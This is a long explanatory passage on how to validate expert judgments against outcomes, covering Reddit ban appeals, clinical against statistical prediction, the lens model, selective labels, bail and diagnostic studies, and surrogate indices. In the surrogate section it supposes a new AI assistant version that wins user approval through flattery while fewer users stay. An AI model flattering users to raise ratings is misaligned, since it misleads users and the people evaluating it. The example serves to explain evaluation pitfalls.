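When a moderator bans someone, the later event most closely tied to that decision is often an appeal. A field experiment on Reddit provides good evidence against treating the reversal rate, the share of appeals that moderators grant, as the share of decisions that were wrong.

For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community of more than 29 million users. For four months in 2022, they randomly divided users who appealed against a ban into two groups. Appeals from the control group went straight to the moderators. Users in the other group first had to fill in a form, describing what they had done, how they might behave in future and which rule they had broken. They also had to pick out acceptable comments from a list. The form took a median of about five minutes, and moderators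 saw an appeal only if the user finished the form.

Only 131 of the 442 users in the second group did so. Moderators granted 42 of their appeals, compared with 48 of 438 in the control group. The reversal rate depends heavily on which appeals we count. The last row of the table assumes that moderators replied to everyone whose appeal they granted.

| Appeals counted | Usual process | With the form |
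|---|---|---|
| All that users submitted | 11% | 10% |
| All that moderators saw | 11% | 32% |
| All that moderators answered | 18% | 40% |

Because users were assigned at random, the original bans should have been about equally sound in both groups. Yet the reversal rate among appeals that moderators saw was almost three times as high with the form. The only difference was how much effort an appeal took, so treating the reversal rate as an error rate would wrongly suggest that moderators had become much worse at deciding whom to ban.

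Users completed the form for 33% of civil appeals but only 9% of those that software classified as toxic. They were also more likely to complete it if their first message resembled past successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mainly removed appeals that would have failed anyway.

That is plausible, but the similar totals don't prove it. The difference between 42 and 48 could easily be chance, and the data are consistent with anything from about 40% fewer successful appeals to 30% more. The form also gave moderators new information, which may have made them more willing to grant the appeals they saw. Some users with good cases could have given up while others succeeded because of their answers, leaving the total about the same.

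Even with a fixed appeals process, the reversal rate depends on who appeals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 bans are mistakes, and 50 wrongly banned users and 100 rightly banned users appeal. Reviewers who make no errors will grant 50 of the 150 appeals, a reversal rate of 33%, although only 10% of the bans were wrong. If another 350 rightly banned users appealed, the rate would fall to 10%, and it would fall further if more of them did.

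A successful appeal also doesn't necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake. The moderators of r/pics wanted to know whether users understood the rules and would follow them in future, and one explained that saying so was enough to get a ban lifted. The appeal decision is also another label from the same team, so it won't reveal errors that the moderators share.

Repeat offenses are a more independent outcome. None of the 90 users whose appeals succeeded got another ban during the experiment, which suggests that the moderators chose well. But a true rate of repeat bans of up to about 3% would be consistent with this result, and users who returned near the end had little time to break another rule. Users whose appeals failed stayed banned, so there is also no way to tell whether they would have behaved just as well.

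To estimate how often bans are wrong, a platform would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. Reviewers would need to judge whether each ban was right when the moderator issued it, and record separately whether the user should now be allowed back.

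## Clinical judgments followed up to patient outcomes

Psychologists and doctors have compared expert judgments with later events since the 1920s, whereas moderators can usually check a ban only against another moderator's opinion. In 1928, the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 recorded facts about each person, such as the crime and any earlier offenses, and counted how many of them experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, though they left many cases undecided. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

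### Clinicians against formulas

In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it, so the same data always give the same answer. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 comparisons of the two methods then available. He credited one study to the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. With that correction, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every comparison.

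An early study by Wittman followed 343 patients with schizophrenia through electroshock therapy. It compared psychiatric staff's predictions of how much each patient would improve with predictions from a scale that added up 30 ratings from the patient's history and examination. Across all patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Many of the 30 ratings were impressions that psychiatrists routinely form, and their weights were set by judgment rather than fitted to the data. The staff's separate observations therefore seem to have carried much more information than their overall forecasts.

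Grove later led a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000, of 136 studies on medical diagnosis, treatment outcomes, job performance, parole and other subjects. It counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The eight studies had no obvious feature in common, and neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how clinicians compared with formulas. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies, limited to mental health practitioners, found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in its most rigorous comparisons. The advantage of formulas is therefore well established but usually moderate.

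### What the clinicians knew

In Grove's collection, no formula had more data than the clinicians it was compared with, and in most studies the clinicians had more. The difference was extreme in Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades, where the formula used only a test score and high school grades. The counselors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

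Many formulas had another advantage, because statisticians had fitted them to cases with known outcomes. Clinicians get much less of this feedback. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann point out in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that physicians often never learn whether they were right, because patients go to another doctor or don't return. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, since Burgess's simple count and Wittman's scale did well without any fitting.

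In some studies, clinicians also have to judge patients without meeting them. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes one in which 67 mental health professionals read hospital admission records and notes but could not predict which of 52 patients would become violent within two years. This is evidence about how well people use a written record, and it doesn't cover what a nurse might notice on the ward. With only 52 patients, the study could also have missed a modest ability to predict, however many professionals took part.

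In medicine, a difference in measured accuracy can also reflect caution rather than knowledge. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, in which researchers checked both doctors and rules against an objective standard. In two of the 46 comparisons, the rules missed fewer cases of disease than the doctors but raised more false alarms. According to the review, such differences probably come from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Whether the doctors or the rules are better then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

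Even where a formula is clearly more accurate, the clinician may know something the formula leaves out. The win counts can't measure this conditional information, because they compare clinicians with formulas and do not test the two together.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, explain that a judge sees only cues that are imperfectly related to the outcome. In the model's first clinical application, in 1955, ten psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median psychologist's estimates correlated at 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

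The lens model equation breaks such a correlation into parts. It uses two linear formulas built from the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judge's estimate. Suppose a doctor looks at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimates how long each patient will live. The values below are invented.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
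| Task predictability, R_e | Correlation between the first formula's predictions and actual survival | 0.80 |
| Consistency, R_s | Correlation between the second formula's predictions and the doctor's estimates | 0.75 |
| Knowledge of the cues, G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.90 |
| Unmodeled knowledge, C | Correlation between the errors of the two formulas | 0.20 |

The correlation between the doctor's estimates and actual survival is then

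r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

= 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

The doctor weighs the cues almost correctly (G = 0.90) and loses more accuracy through inconsistency. If the hospital replaced the doctor with the second formula, R_s would become 1 and the correlation would rise to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Researchers call this bootstrapping, in a different sense from the resampling method. The formula was fitted only to the doctor's judgments, yet it predicts survival better than the doctor does because it gives identical slides the same score. Fitting a formula directly to survival would raise the correlation to 0.80.

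The last term, C, is the correlation between judgment and outcome that remains after accounting for the cues, so it would reflect knowledge from outside them. If all the variables are normally distributed, the conditional information is −½ log₂(1 − C²), or 0.03 bits in this example. Kaufmann and colleagues report that earlier studies found an average C of 0.08, which corresponds to 0.005 bits.

That average is weak evidence that clinicians know nothing beyond the recorded cues, because in many lens model studies they judged written profiles or test results and there was little else for them to know. C can also be positive when a clinician uses only the recorded cues. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, a linear formula can't describe that, so a doctor who knows it will have a positive C. R_s is similarly ambiguous, because a doctor who changes an estimate in response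 to something the patient said will appear inconsistent if the formula leaves out the conversation.

### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 patients who arrived at three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency doctors saw each patient in person and decided whether to admit them. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome, meaning that they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

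For comparison, the researchers used the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 are safe to send home. The first three columns of figures below come from the study, and the rest follow from the 42% base rate.

| Who is admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes missed per 1,000 patients | Admitted without an adverse outcome per 1,000 | Bits |
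|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 99% | 24% | 55% | 4 | 441 | 0.10 |
| Score above 0 | 99% | 19% | 53% | 4 | 470 | 0.07 |
| Score above 1 | 98% | 33% | 60% | 8 | 389 | 0.13 |
| Score above 2 | 97% | 43% | 66% | 13 | 331 | 0.18 |
| Score above 7 | 73% | 84% | 79% | 113 | 93 | 0.25 |

The doctors were less accurate than the score at three of the four cutoffs. Their decisions carried 0.10 bits of information about the outcome, compared with 0.25 bits for the score at a cutoff of 7.

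1. A 42% chance of an adverse outcome has an entropy of 0.98 bits.
2. Doctors admitted 86% of patients. These had a 49% chance of an adverse outcome, which leaves almost exactly one bit.
3. Doctors discharged the other 14%, who had a 3% chance, which leaves 0.19 bits.
4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.86 × 1.00 + 0.14 × 0.19 = 0.88 bits, so the decision removed 0.10.

A discharge was therefore very informative but rare, while an admission was common and barely changed the odds. The decisions carried little information more because doctors were cautious than because they couldn't tell which patients would be fine. Even if all of the 14% of patients they discharged had been fine, the decisions would have carried only about 0.13 bits, which is fairly close to what they did carry.

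The doctors' caution was also sensible. Per 1,000 patients, the cutoff of 7 avoids 348 of their extra admissions but misses 109 more adverse outcomes. If missing an adverse outcome is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the doctors' decisions are better than the cutoff, even though they carry less than half as many bits. A hospital that wanted to know what its doctors could tell about risk would do better to ask them for a probability as well as a decision, because the decision records only whether the patient was above or below a very low threshold.

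### Swapping decisions between matched patients

The table can't show whether the doctors knew anything the score left out. For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can simply ask. To look for such knowledge, Alur and colleagues tested the null hypothesis

Y ⊥ L | X

The test checks whether the doctor's decision L is independent of the outcome Y once the nine facts X are known or, equivalently, whether the conditional information I(Y;L|X) is zero.

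1. Pair up patients who have the same nine values, using each patient only once.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two doctors' decisions, leaving the outcomes where they are.
3. Count how many decisions now match the outcomes.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled datasets that match the outcomes at least as well as the real one.

If doctors used only the nine facts, or if anything else they used was irrelevant, a swap would be as likely to improve the match as to worsen it. The test doesn't need a model of how doctors decide or a particular algorithm to compare them with.

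A swap changes the count only when doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. The middle columns show how often, in those pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome.

| Pairs | Admitted the right patient | Admitted the wrong patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
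| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

With 1,000 pairs, doctors chose correctly in 42 of the 44 informative cases, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. The two patients in each of these pairs had the same score, so the score could not have separated them. No other algorithm limited to the same nine values could have separated them either. Using more pairs increases the test's power but requires matching patients who are less alike. In the last row, 265 of the 1,808 pairs were not identical, which slightly weakens the guarantee against false positives.

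The small p-value shows that the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts, but it does not measure how much. The counts give a rough estimate. Across all patients, the covariance between admission and adverse outcome was 0.42 × 0.58 × (0.99 + 0.24 − 1) = 0.056. Within matched pairs, it was (66 − 4) / (2 × 1,808) = 0.017. About 30% of the association between the doctors' decisions and the outcomes therefore remains after matching on the nine facts, and the rest overlaps with what the score uses.

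The doctors may simply have had more precise numbers. The score puts hemoglobin and blood pressure into broad bands, so a doctor who read the exact values could distinguish two patients whose banded values were the same. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other versions of the nine facts, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation. The hospitals may also have differed. If one saw sicker patients and admitted people more readily, the test would also attribute that pattern to the doctors' knowledge. Since urgent treatment in the hospital counts as an adverse outcome, the decision to admit could also affect the recorded outcome, though a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on that treatment.

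The finding supports keeping the doctor's judgment as an input when the alternative is a formula based on these nine facts. An algorithm that read the whole medical record might recover part of what the doctors knew, including any recorded prescriptions for blood thinners.

### Asking the doctor only where the algorithm is stuck

Exact matching can leave groups too small to show which patients would benefit most from a doctor's opinion. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a later analysis of the same hospitals' data, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found that 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical values, and most groups contained only a handful of people.

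Their solution is to group patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, even if their values differ. A group S qualifies if every algorithm f of that type satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for some small α, so that the algorithm's predictions have almost no linear relationship with the outcome inside the group. If the doctor's decisions still do, they add something. A straight-line prediction of Y from the doctor's judgment L reduces the squared error within the group by Cov(Y,L)² / Var(L). The variance of anything between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y,L)². Alur and colleagues prove that the resulting prediction beats every algorithm of the chosen type by at least this much, less 2α. Where the doctor's judgment is unrelated to the outcome, the method ignores it.

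They applied this to decision trees that ask up to three questions about a patient, which produced seven groups. In another 724 patients, doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within the groups. But adding the decisions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. Always forecasting the base rate would give an error of about 0.24, so most of the reduction came from sorting patients into the seven groups.

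A hospital could also admit everyone in some groups, discharge everyone in others and leave the rest to the doctor. With three options for each of seven groups, there are 2,187 such policies. One of them consults the doctor about only 14% of patients, all from a single group.

| Policy | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for everyone | 99.7% | 77.0% |
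| Doctors decide for one group | 97.4% | 53.6% |

This would spare many people a hospital stay and save doctors time, but Alur and colleagues warn that it falls short of the guideline standard of 99% sensitivity. The doctors' contribution is also unclear. In the full sample, admitting everyone with a score above 2 caught 97% of adverse outcomes and admitted 57% of other patients, with no doctor involved. The difference between 57% and 53.6% is within the margin of error for 724 patients. The researchers also used those patients to pick out attractive policies from the 2,187, and the best of so many will tend to look better than it is.

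*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tested the approach on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists performed about as well as the algorithms. All eight algorithms gave a positive result on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and only the radiologists' answers could distinguish between those patients.

The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106. Using this radiologist's answers instead of the algorithms' would therefore have raised the number of correct answers from 106 to 107. The third radiologist's answers would also have given 107, and the second's only 97. The first radiologist's answers carried about 0.05 bits of information that the algorithms' yes/no answers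 lacked, but whether to act on them depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm.

The answer key in this study was the majority vote of five other radiologists, not the patient's later outcome, so some of the 0.05 bits may reflect habits that radiologists share. The same paper also tested guesses against a factual outcome. People looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best set of guessers was right 67.3% of the time and an algorithm 72.2%, but the guesses still predicted success among groups to which the algorithm gave similar chances. This result supports the claim that less accurate judges can add information, but it doesn't show that radiologists do.

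### Knee X-rays and pain

Some important outcomes, such as pain, can only be reported by the patient. Radiologists grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, by looking for visible damage. Black patients tend to report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grades don't capture. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation.

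The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in patients' reported pain. A neural network trained to predict that pain directly from the X-rays accounted for 43%, so the images contained information about pain that was missing from the grades.

The radiologists may have applied the grading scale correctly. The scale describes certain kinds of damage, and the mistake is using it as a label for how much a knee hurts, for example when deciding who should get a replacement. Adding more raters would not fix this, just as it would not have helped with the programmers who trusted tidy code. Pierson and colleagues could detect the gap between grades and pain only because someone had also asked the patients how much their knees hurt.

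## Natural experiments and the problem of missing outcomes

Every patient in the knee study could report their pain, whatever grade the radiologist gave. In many other settings, the judgment itself determines whether anyone learns the outcome. If a moderator removes a post, nobody sees whether it would have caused harm. A patient whom a doctor doesn't test never gets a result, and nobody uses an answer that a rater rejects. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means the recorded outcomes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it. Medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients get a definitive test.

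### How much the missing outcomes matter

Suppose moderators judge 1,000 posts, remove 400 and keep 600. Of the kept posts, 60 (10%) cause harm. How much information the moderators' decisions carry about harm depends on how many of the removed posts would have caused it.

| Removed posts that would have caused harm | Harmful posts in total | Share of harmful posts removed | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
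| 10% | 100 | 40% | 0 |
| 40% | 220 | 73% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 340 | 82% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 460 | 87% | 0.71 |

At 10%, the moderators did no better than if they had removed posts at random. At 100%, the only remaining uncertainty is about the kept posts. The records fit every row equally well, and more records wouldn't help because they would also lack outcomes for the removed posts.

If the analysis drops the removed posts, every remaining post has the label "keep", and a label that never varies carries no information. Recording the removed posts as harmless, because no harm followed, is worse. Harm would then come from 10% of the kept posts and none of the removed ones, so the decisions would appear to carry 0.05 bits of information about harm, with removal wrongly indicating that a post was harmless.

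*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that models trained on such data estimate how likely an outcome is among cases that a person has already selected, not among all cases. If moderators keep only the threats that are obvious jokes, a model trained on the kept posts may learn that threats are harmless.

### When the judgment changes the outcome

Sometimes everyone's outcome is recorded, but the decision has changed some of the outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this an intervention effect and distinguishes it from selective labels. Suppose nurses mark 100 of 1,000 patients as urgent, and 60 of them would deteriorate if they had to wait. Prompt treatment prevents 55 of those 60 cases. Among the other 900 patients, 45 deteriorate. The recorded deterioration rate is 5% in both groups, so the urgent label seems uninformative, although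 it carries 0.13 bits about who would have deteriorated without prompt treatment.

To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to define the outcome under one fixed decision, such as "if the patient waits" or "if the post stays up". Outcomes for patients who were treated promptly then count as missing. Annotators' labels on AI answers mostly don't affect the outcome. For example, calling a program faulty doesn't change whether it works.

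### Releasing a random sample

A platform can estimate the missing outcomes by putting a random sample of removed posts back online. Suppose it restores 100 of the 400 removed posts, and 40 of them cause harm. If the same rate holds for all 400, 160 of them would have caused harm. With the 60 harmful posts that moderators kept, the total is 220 out of 1,000, and the decisions carry about 0.09 bits of information about harm, as in the second row of the table.

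The 40% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points. If we ignore the smaller uncertainty about the kept posts, the decisions carry between roughly 0.05 and 0.15 bits. Without the release, the range was 0 to 0.71 bits.

The platform can release different kinds of removed posts at different rates. It could release half of the borderline posts and one in 50 of the others, then count each released borderline post as two posts and each of the others as 50. But every removed post needs a known chance of release above zero, or the estimate won't cover all removals.

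In this example, the platform caused 40 harms to find out how good its moderators were. That might be acceptable for spam or mild insults, but not for credible threats or images of child abuse. Showing the released posts to only a few people would reduce the harm, but it might make the posts look safer than they are.

In medicine, researchers can often randomize in the safer direction. A hospital could test a random sample of patients whom doctors would have sent home untested. Nobody would lose care, though some tests carry risks. Rejected programs pose hardly any dilemma, because a developer can run them on an isolated computer.

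*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates selective labels to bandit problems, in which a decision-maker sees only the result of the option they chose. Someone who will face many similar cases may gain by sometimes accepting a doubtful one, because the result can improve later decisions.

### Substitutes for a release

Some studies can follow up people whichever way the decision went, as the bleeding study did by counting patients who went home and returned within 30 days. When that is impossible, a platform can ask more people to review the removed posts, but this only adds labels.

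*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) supplements observed outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. In simulations with selective labels, this approach did better than the alternatives in every case except the method's known failure mode. But consistent experts may still share an error, as the Group A programmers do.

Statistical adjustment assigns each removed post the harm rate of kept posts with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets an exact answer only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded data, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what the outcome would have been, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Otherwise, the data give only a range, like the one from 0 to 0.71 bits.

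Both assumptions are doubtful for moderation. Moderators may react to a conversation that the dataset leaves out, and they may remove every post of some kinds, leaving no kept posts of those kinds for comparison.

### How strict and lenient raters help

Assigning reviewers by chance can sometimes partly substitute for a random release. If a platform sends each post to whichever moderator is free, some posts that a strict moderator would remove will reach a lenient one who keeps them.

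Suppose one strict moderator made the decisions in the example, and a lenient moderator gets another 1,000 posts at random. The lenient moderator removes 200 and keeps 800, and 120 of the posts kept cause harm.

1. Because chance assigned the posts, both sets should contain about the same number of harmful ones.
2. The lenient moderator's set contains at least 120 harmful posts. It contains at most 320, if all 200 removed posts would have caused harm.
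3. The strict moderator's set should also contain between 120 and 320. Sixty of these are among the kept posts, so between 60 and 260 are among the 400 removed posts, or 15% to 65%.
4. The strict moderator's decisions therefore carry between 0.004 and 0.25 bits.

The upper limit has fallen from 0.71 to 0.25 bits without anyone deliberately releasing posts. If a third moderator removed only 20 of 1,000 posts, we would know the number of harmful posts to within 20, apart from sampling error.

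Analysts often also estimate the harm rate of the extra posts that the lenient moderator kept. The lenient moderator kept 200 more posts than the strict one, including 60 more harmful posts, so the rate appears to be 30%. This estimate assumes that the strict moderator would remove every post that the lenient one would remove.

Even the wider range depends on how the platform assigns posts to moderators. If experienced moderators take the hardest cases, the two sets of posts aren't comparable. Analysts can check whether recorded features such as topic and language are balanced, but not whether unrecorded ones are. The choice of moderator must also affect harm only through the decision to keep or remove a post. If the strict moderator also warns authors privately, the warnings may reduce the number of kept posts that cause harm.

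### Judges and bail

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court or committed another offense if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges in New York City to compare their decisions with an algorithm's.

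They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. The algorithm then chose the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. In the moderation example, an algorithm would remove 200 of the 800 posts that the lenient moderator kept. It would do better than the strict moderator if more than 60 of those 200 were harmful.

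This comparison works without outcomes for jailed defendants, but it can't show what would happen if judges released more people than the most lenient ones do. Matching the release rates also matters, because a judge who jails more people will see less crime among those released even if that judge is no better at judging risk.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In a policy simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime (including failure to appear) by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The simulation is weaker evidence than the comparison between judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released.

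A less accurate judge can still add information, so neither result shows that judges know nothing beyond the algorithm's data. Judges may also have aims that the outcome leaves out, such as keeping a parent at home, so some apparent errors may be deliberate.

### Radiologists and pneumonia

Two raters may differ because one is stricter or more skilled. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated strictness from skill among radiologists checking chest X-rays for pneumonia at American veterans' hospitals. If a radiologist misses a case, the patient may soon return with pneumonia. False alarms are harder to detect, because a patient who was never ill also appears to recover after treatment.

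Suppose chance assigns 1,000 patients to each of two radiologists. The first diagnoses 90 and misses 10 cases, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 15. If S patients in each group have pneumonia, then

false alarms = diagnoses − (S − misses)

The first radiologist has 100 − S false alarms and the second has 135 − S. Nobody knows S, but it cancels out of the difference, so the second radiologist has 35 more false alarms as well as five more misses. Greater caution should reduce misses, so it can't explain this, and the second radiologist must be less skilled.

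The real data showed the same pattern. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases.

Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. In their model, radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so those who know they are less skilled sensibly diagnose more people. Making everyone diagnose at the same rate could cause more misses, and improving skill works better in the model than imposing uniform guidelines.

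This is a serious problem for the 30% estimate in the moderation example. If the strict moderator is also less skilled, they will keep some harmful posts that the lenient one would remove, so the estimate no longer describes a single group of borderline posts. The range from 0.004 to 0.25 bits remains valid because it requires only that both moderators receive similar posts and affect harm only through their decisions.

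### Testing for heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studies whether doctors test the right patients for a heart attack, using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% received a stent or had open-heart surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

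Test results are known for patients who were tested. An algorithm using 16,405 pieces of information about each patient identified many tests that were unlikely to help. In the fifth of tests with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, compared with $46,000 in the highest fifth.

For untested patients, the algorithm's predictions were too high. They implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. The doctors had information that the algorithm lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Adding ECG data lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had it. The doctors' decisions not to test therefore carried information beyond the other recorded data, and an analyst who trusted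 the algorithm would have mistaken many of those decisions for errors.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Overall, 1.1% died or had another serious heart-related event, below the 2% at which guidelines recommend considering a test. The rate was 8.3% in the two groups with the highest predicted risk, which made up 0.9% of untested patients.

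Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event, which is good evidence that doctors had overlooked some of them. If doctors had recognized the danger but considered these patients too frail for treatment, they would normally have ordered at least an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The third source was a natural experiment. Patients who arrived at different times met different triage teams, and some teams' patients were more likely to be tested. On average, more testing had no significant effect on health. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least, a reduction of about a third.

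An effect that large is hard to explain by testing alone. In one example, high-risk patients arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If that small difference caused the whole fall in deaths, about four in five extra tests would have saved a life. A separate estimate suggests larger differences between shifts, with testing rates of 32.3% in the top quarter and 18.1% on average. On that estimate, the extra tests could still have saved up to one life for every five or six done.

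Triage teams that notice more warning signs may also get patients other care sooner. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that generally better care should have helped lower-risk patients too, though it could matter most for the sickest. The natural experiment is evidence that more testing helps high-risk patients, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

These data also don't provide a single bit count for the decision to test, because the outcome is a positive result for tested patients and a serious event within 30 days for untested patients. Putting both in one table would treat them as the same outcome.

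### When an early label can replace a late outcome

Other outcomes arrive too late to be useful. A company can collect ratings of a new AI assistant within hours, but may need a year to learn whether its users are better off. Clinical researchers face the same problem when they compare treatments using an early measurement, called a surrogate.

Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* that a surrogate must provide a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) list the conditions, given here for a treatment A, an early label L and a late outcome Y.

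- A affects Y.
- A affects L.
- L is associated with Y.
- A has no further effect on Y once L is known.

Surrogacy, the requirement that A have no further effect, means that I(Y;A|L) = 0. This is a much stronger condition than a correlation between the label and the outcome. Suppose 50% of users are satisfied with an assistant, and a year later 80% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users still use it. Overall, 60% of users stay, and satisfaction carries 0.12 bits of information about who does.

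A new version raises satisfaction to 60%. Using the old rates, the company predicts that 64% of users will stay. But if the new version wins approval through flattery, perhaps only 65% of its satisfied users will stay. If 40% of dissatisfied users still stay, the overall share falls to 55%. The ratings helped predict which individual users would stay, but the rise in satisfaction wrongly suggested that the new version would increase the overall share.

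*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early one. For example, enthusiastic users may both rate an assistant highly and keep using it, so the historical data overstate how much raising other users' ratings would help retain them.

Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measurements into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes the method.

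1. Use older data that include both early measurements and late outcomes to fit a prediction rule.
2. Run a new experiment and collect only the early measurements.
3. Predict the late outcome for each person.
4. Compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method needs three assumptions. First, assignment to treatment in the new experiment must be as good as random, given the recorded background data. Second, the early measurements and background data must satisfy surrogacy. Third, the link between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in the old data and the new experiment, a condition called comparability. A new kind of flattery could violate both surrogacy and comparability.

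Adding early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because they can capture more of the ways a change affects people. But companies often use the term loosely. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some practitioners apply it to a short-term effect multiplied by a conversion factor.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared an index based on two weeks of data from Netflix experiments with results after two months. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% also passed on the two-month results. The index would have approved 65% of the changes that passed after two months. Noise in the two-month results may explain some of the disagreements, and those results are themselves a stand-in for longer-term effects.

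*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) had a longer follow-up of 18 months. After the first month, estimates from its index were statistically indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over the full period. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. The index was therefore more useful than early revenue alone, but the outcome tested was revenue, which a company can measure directly.

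### When cost stands in for illness

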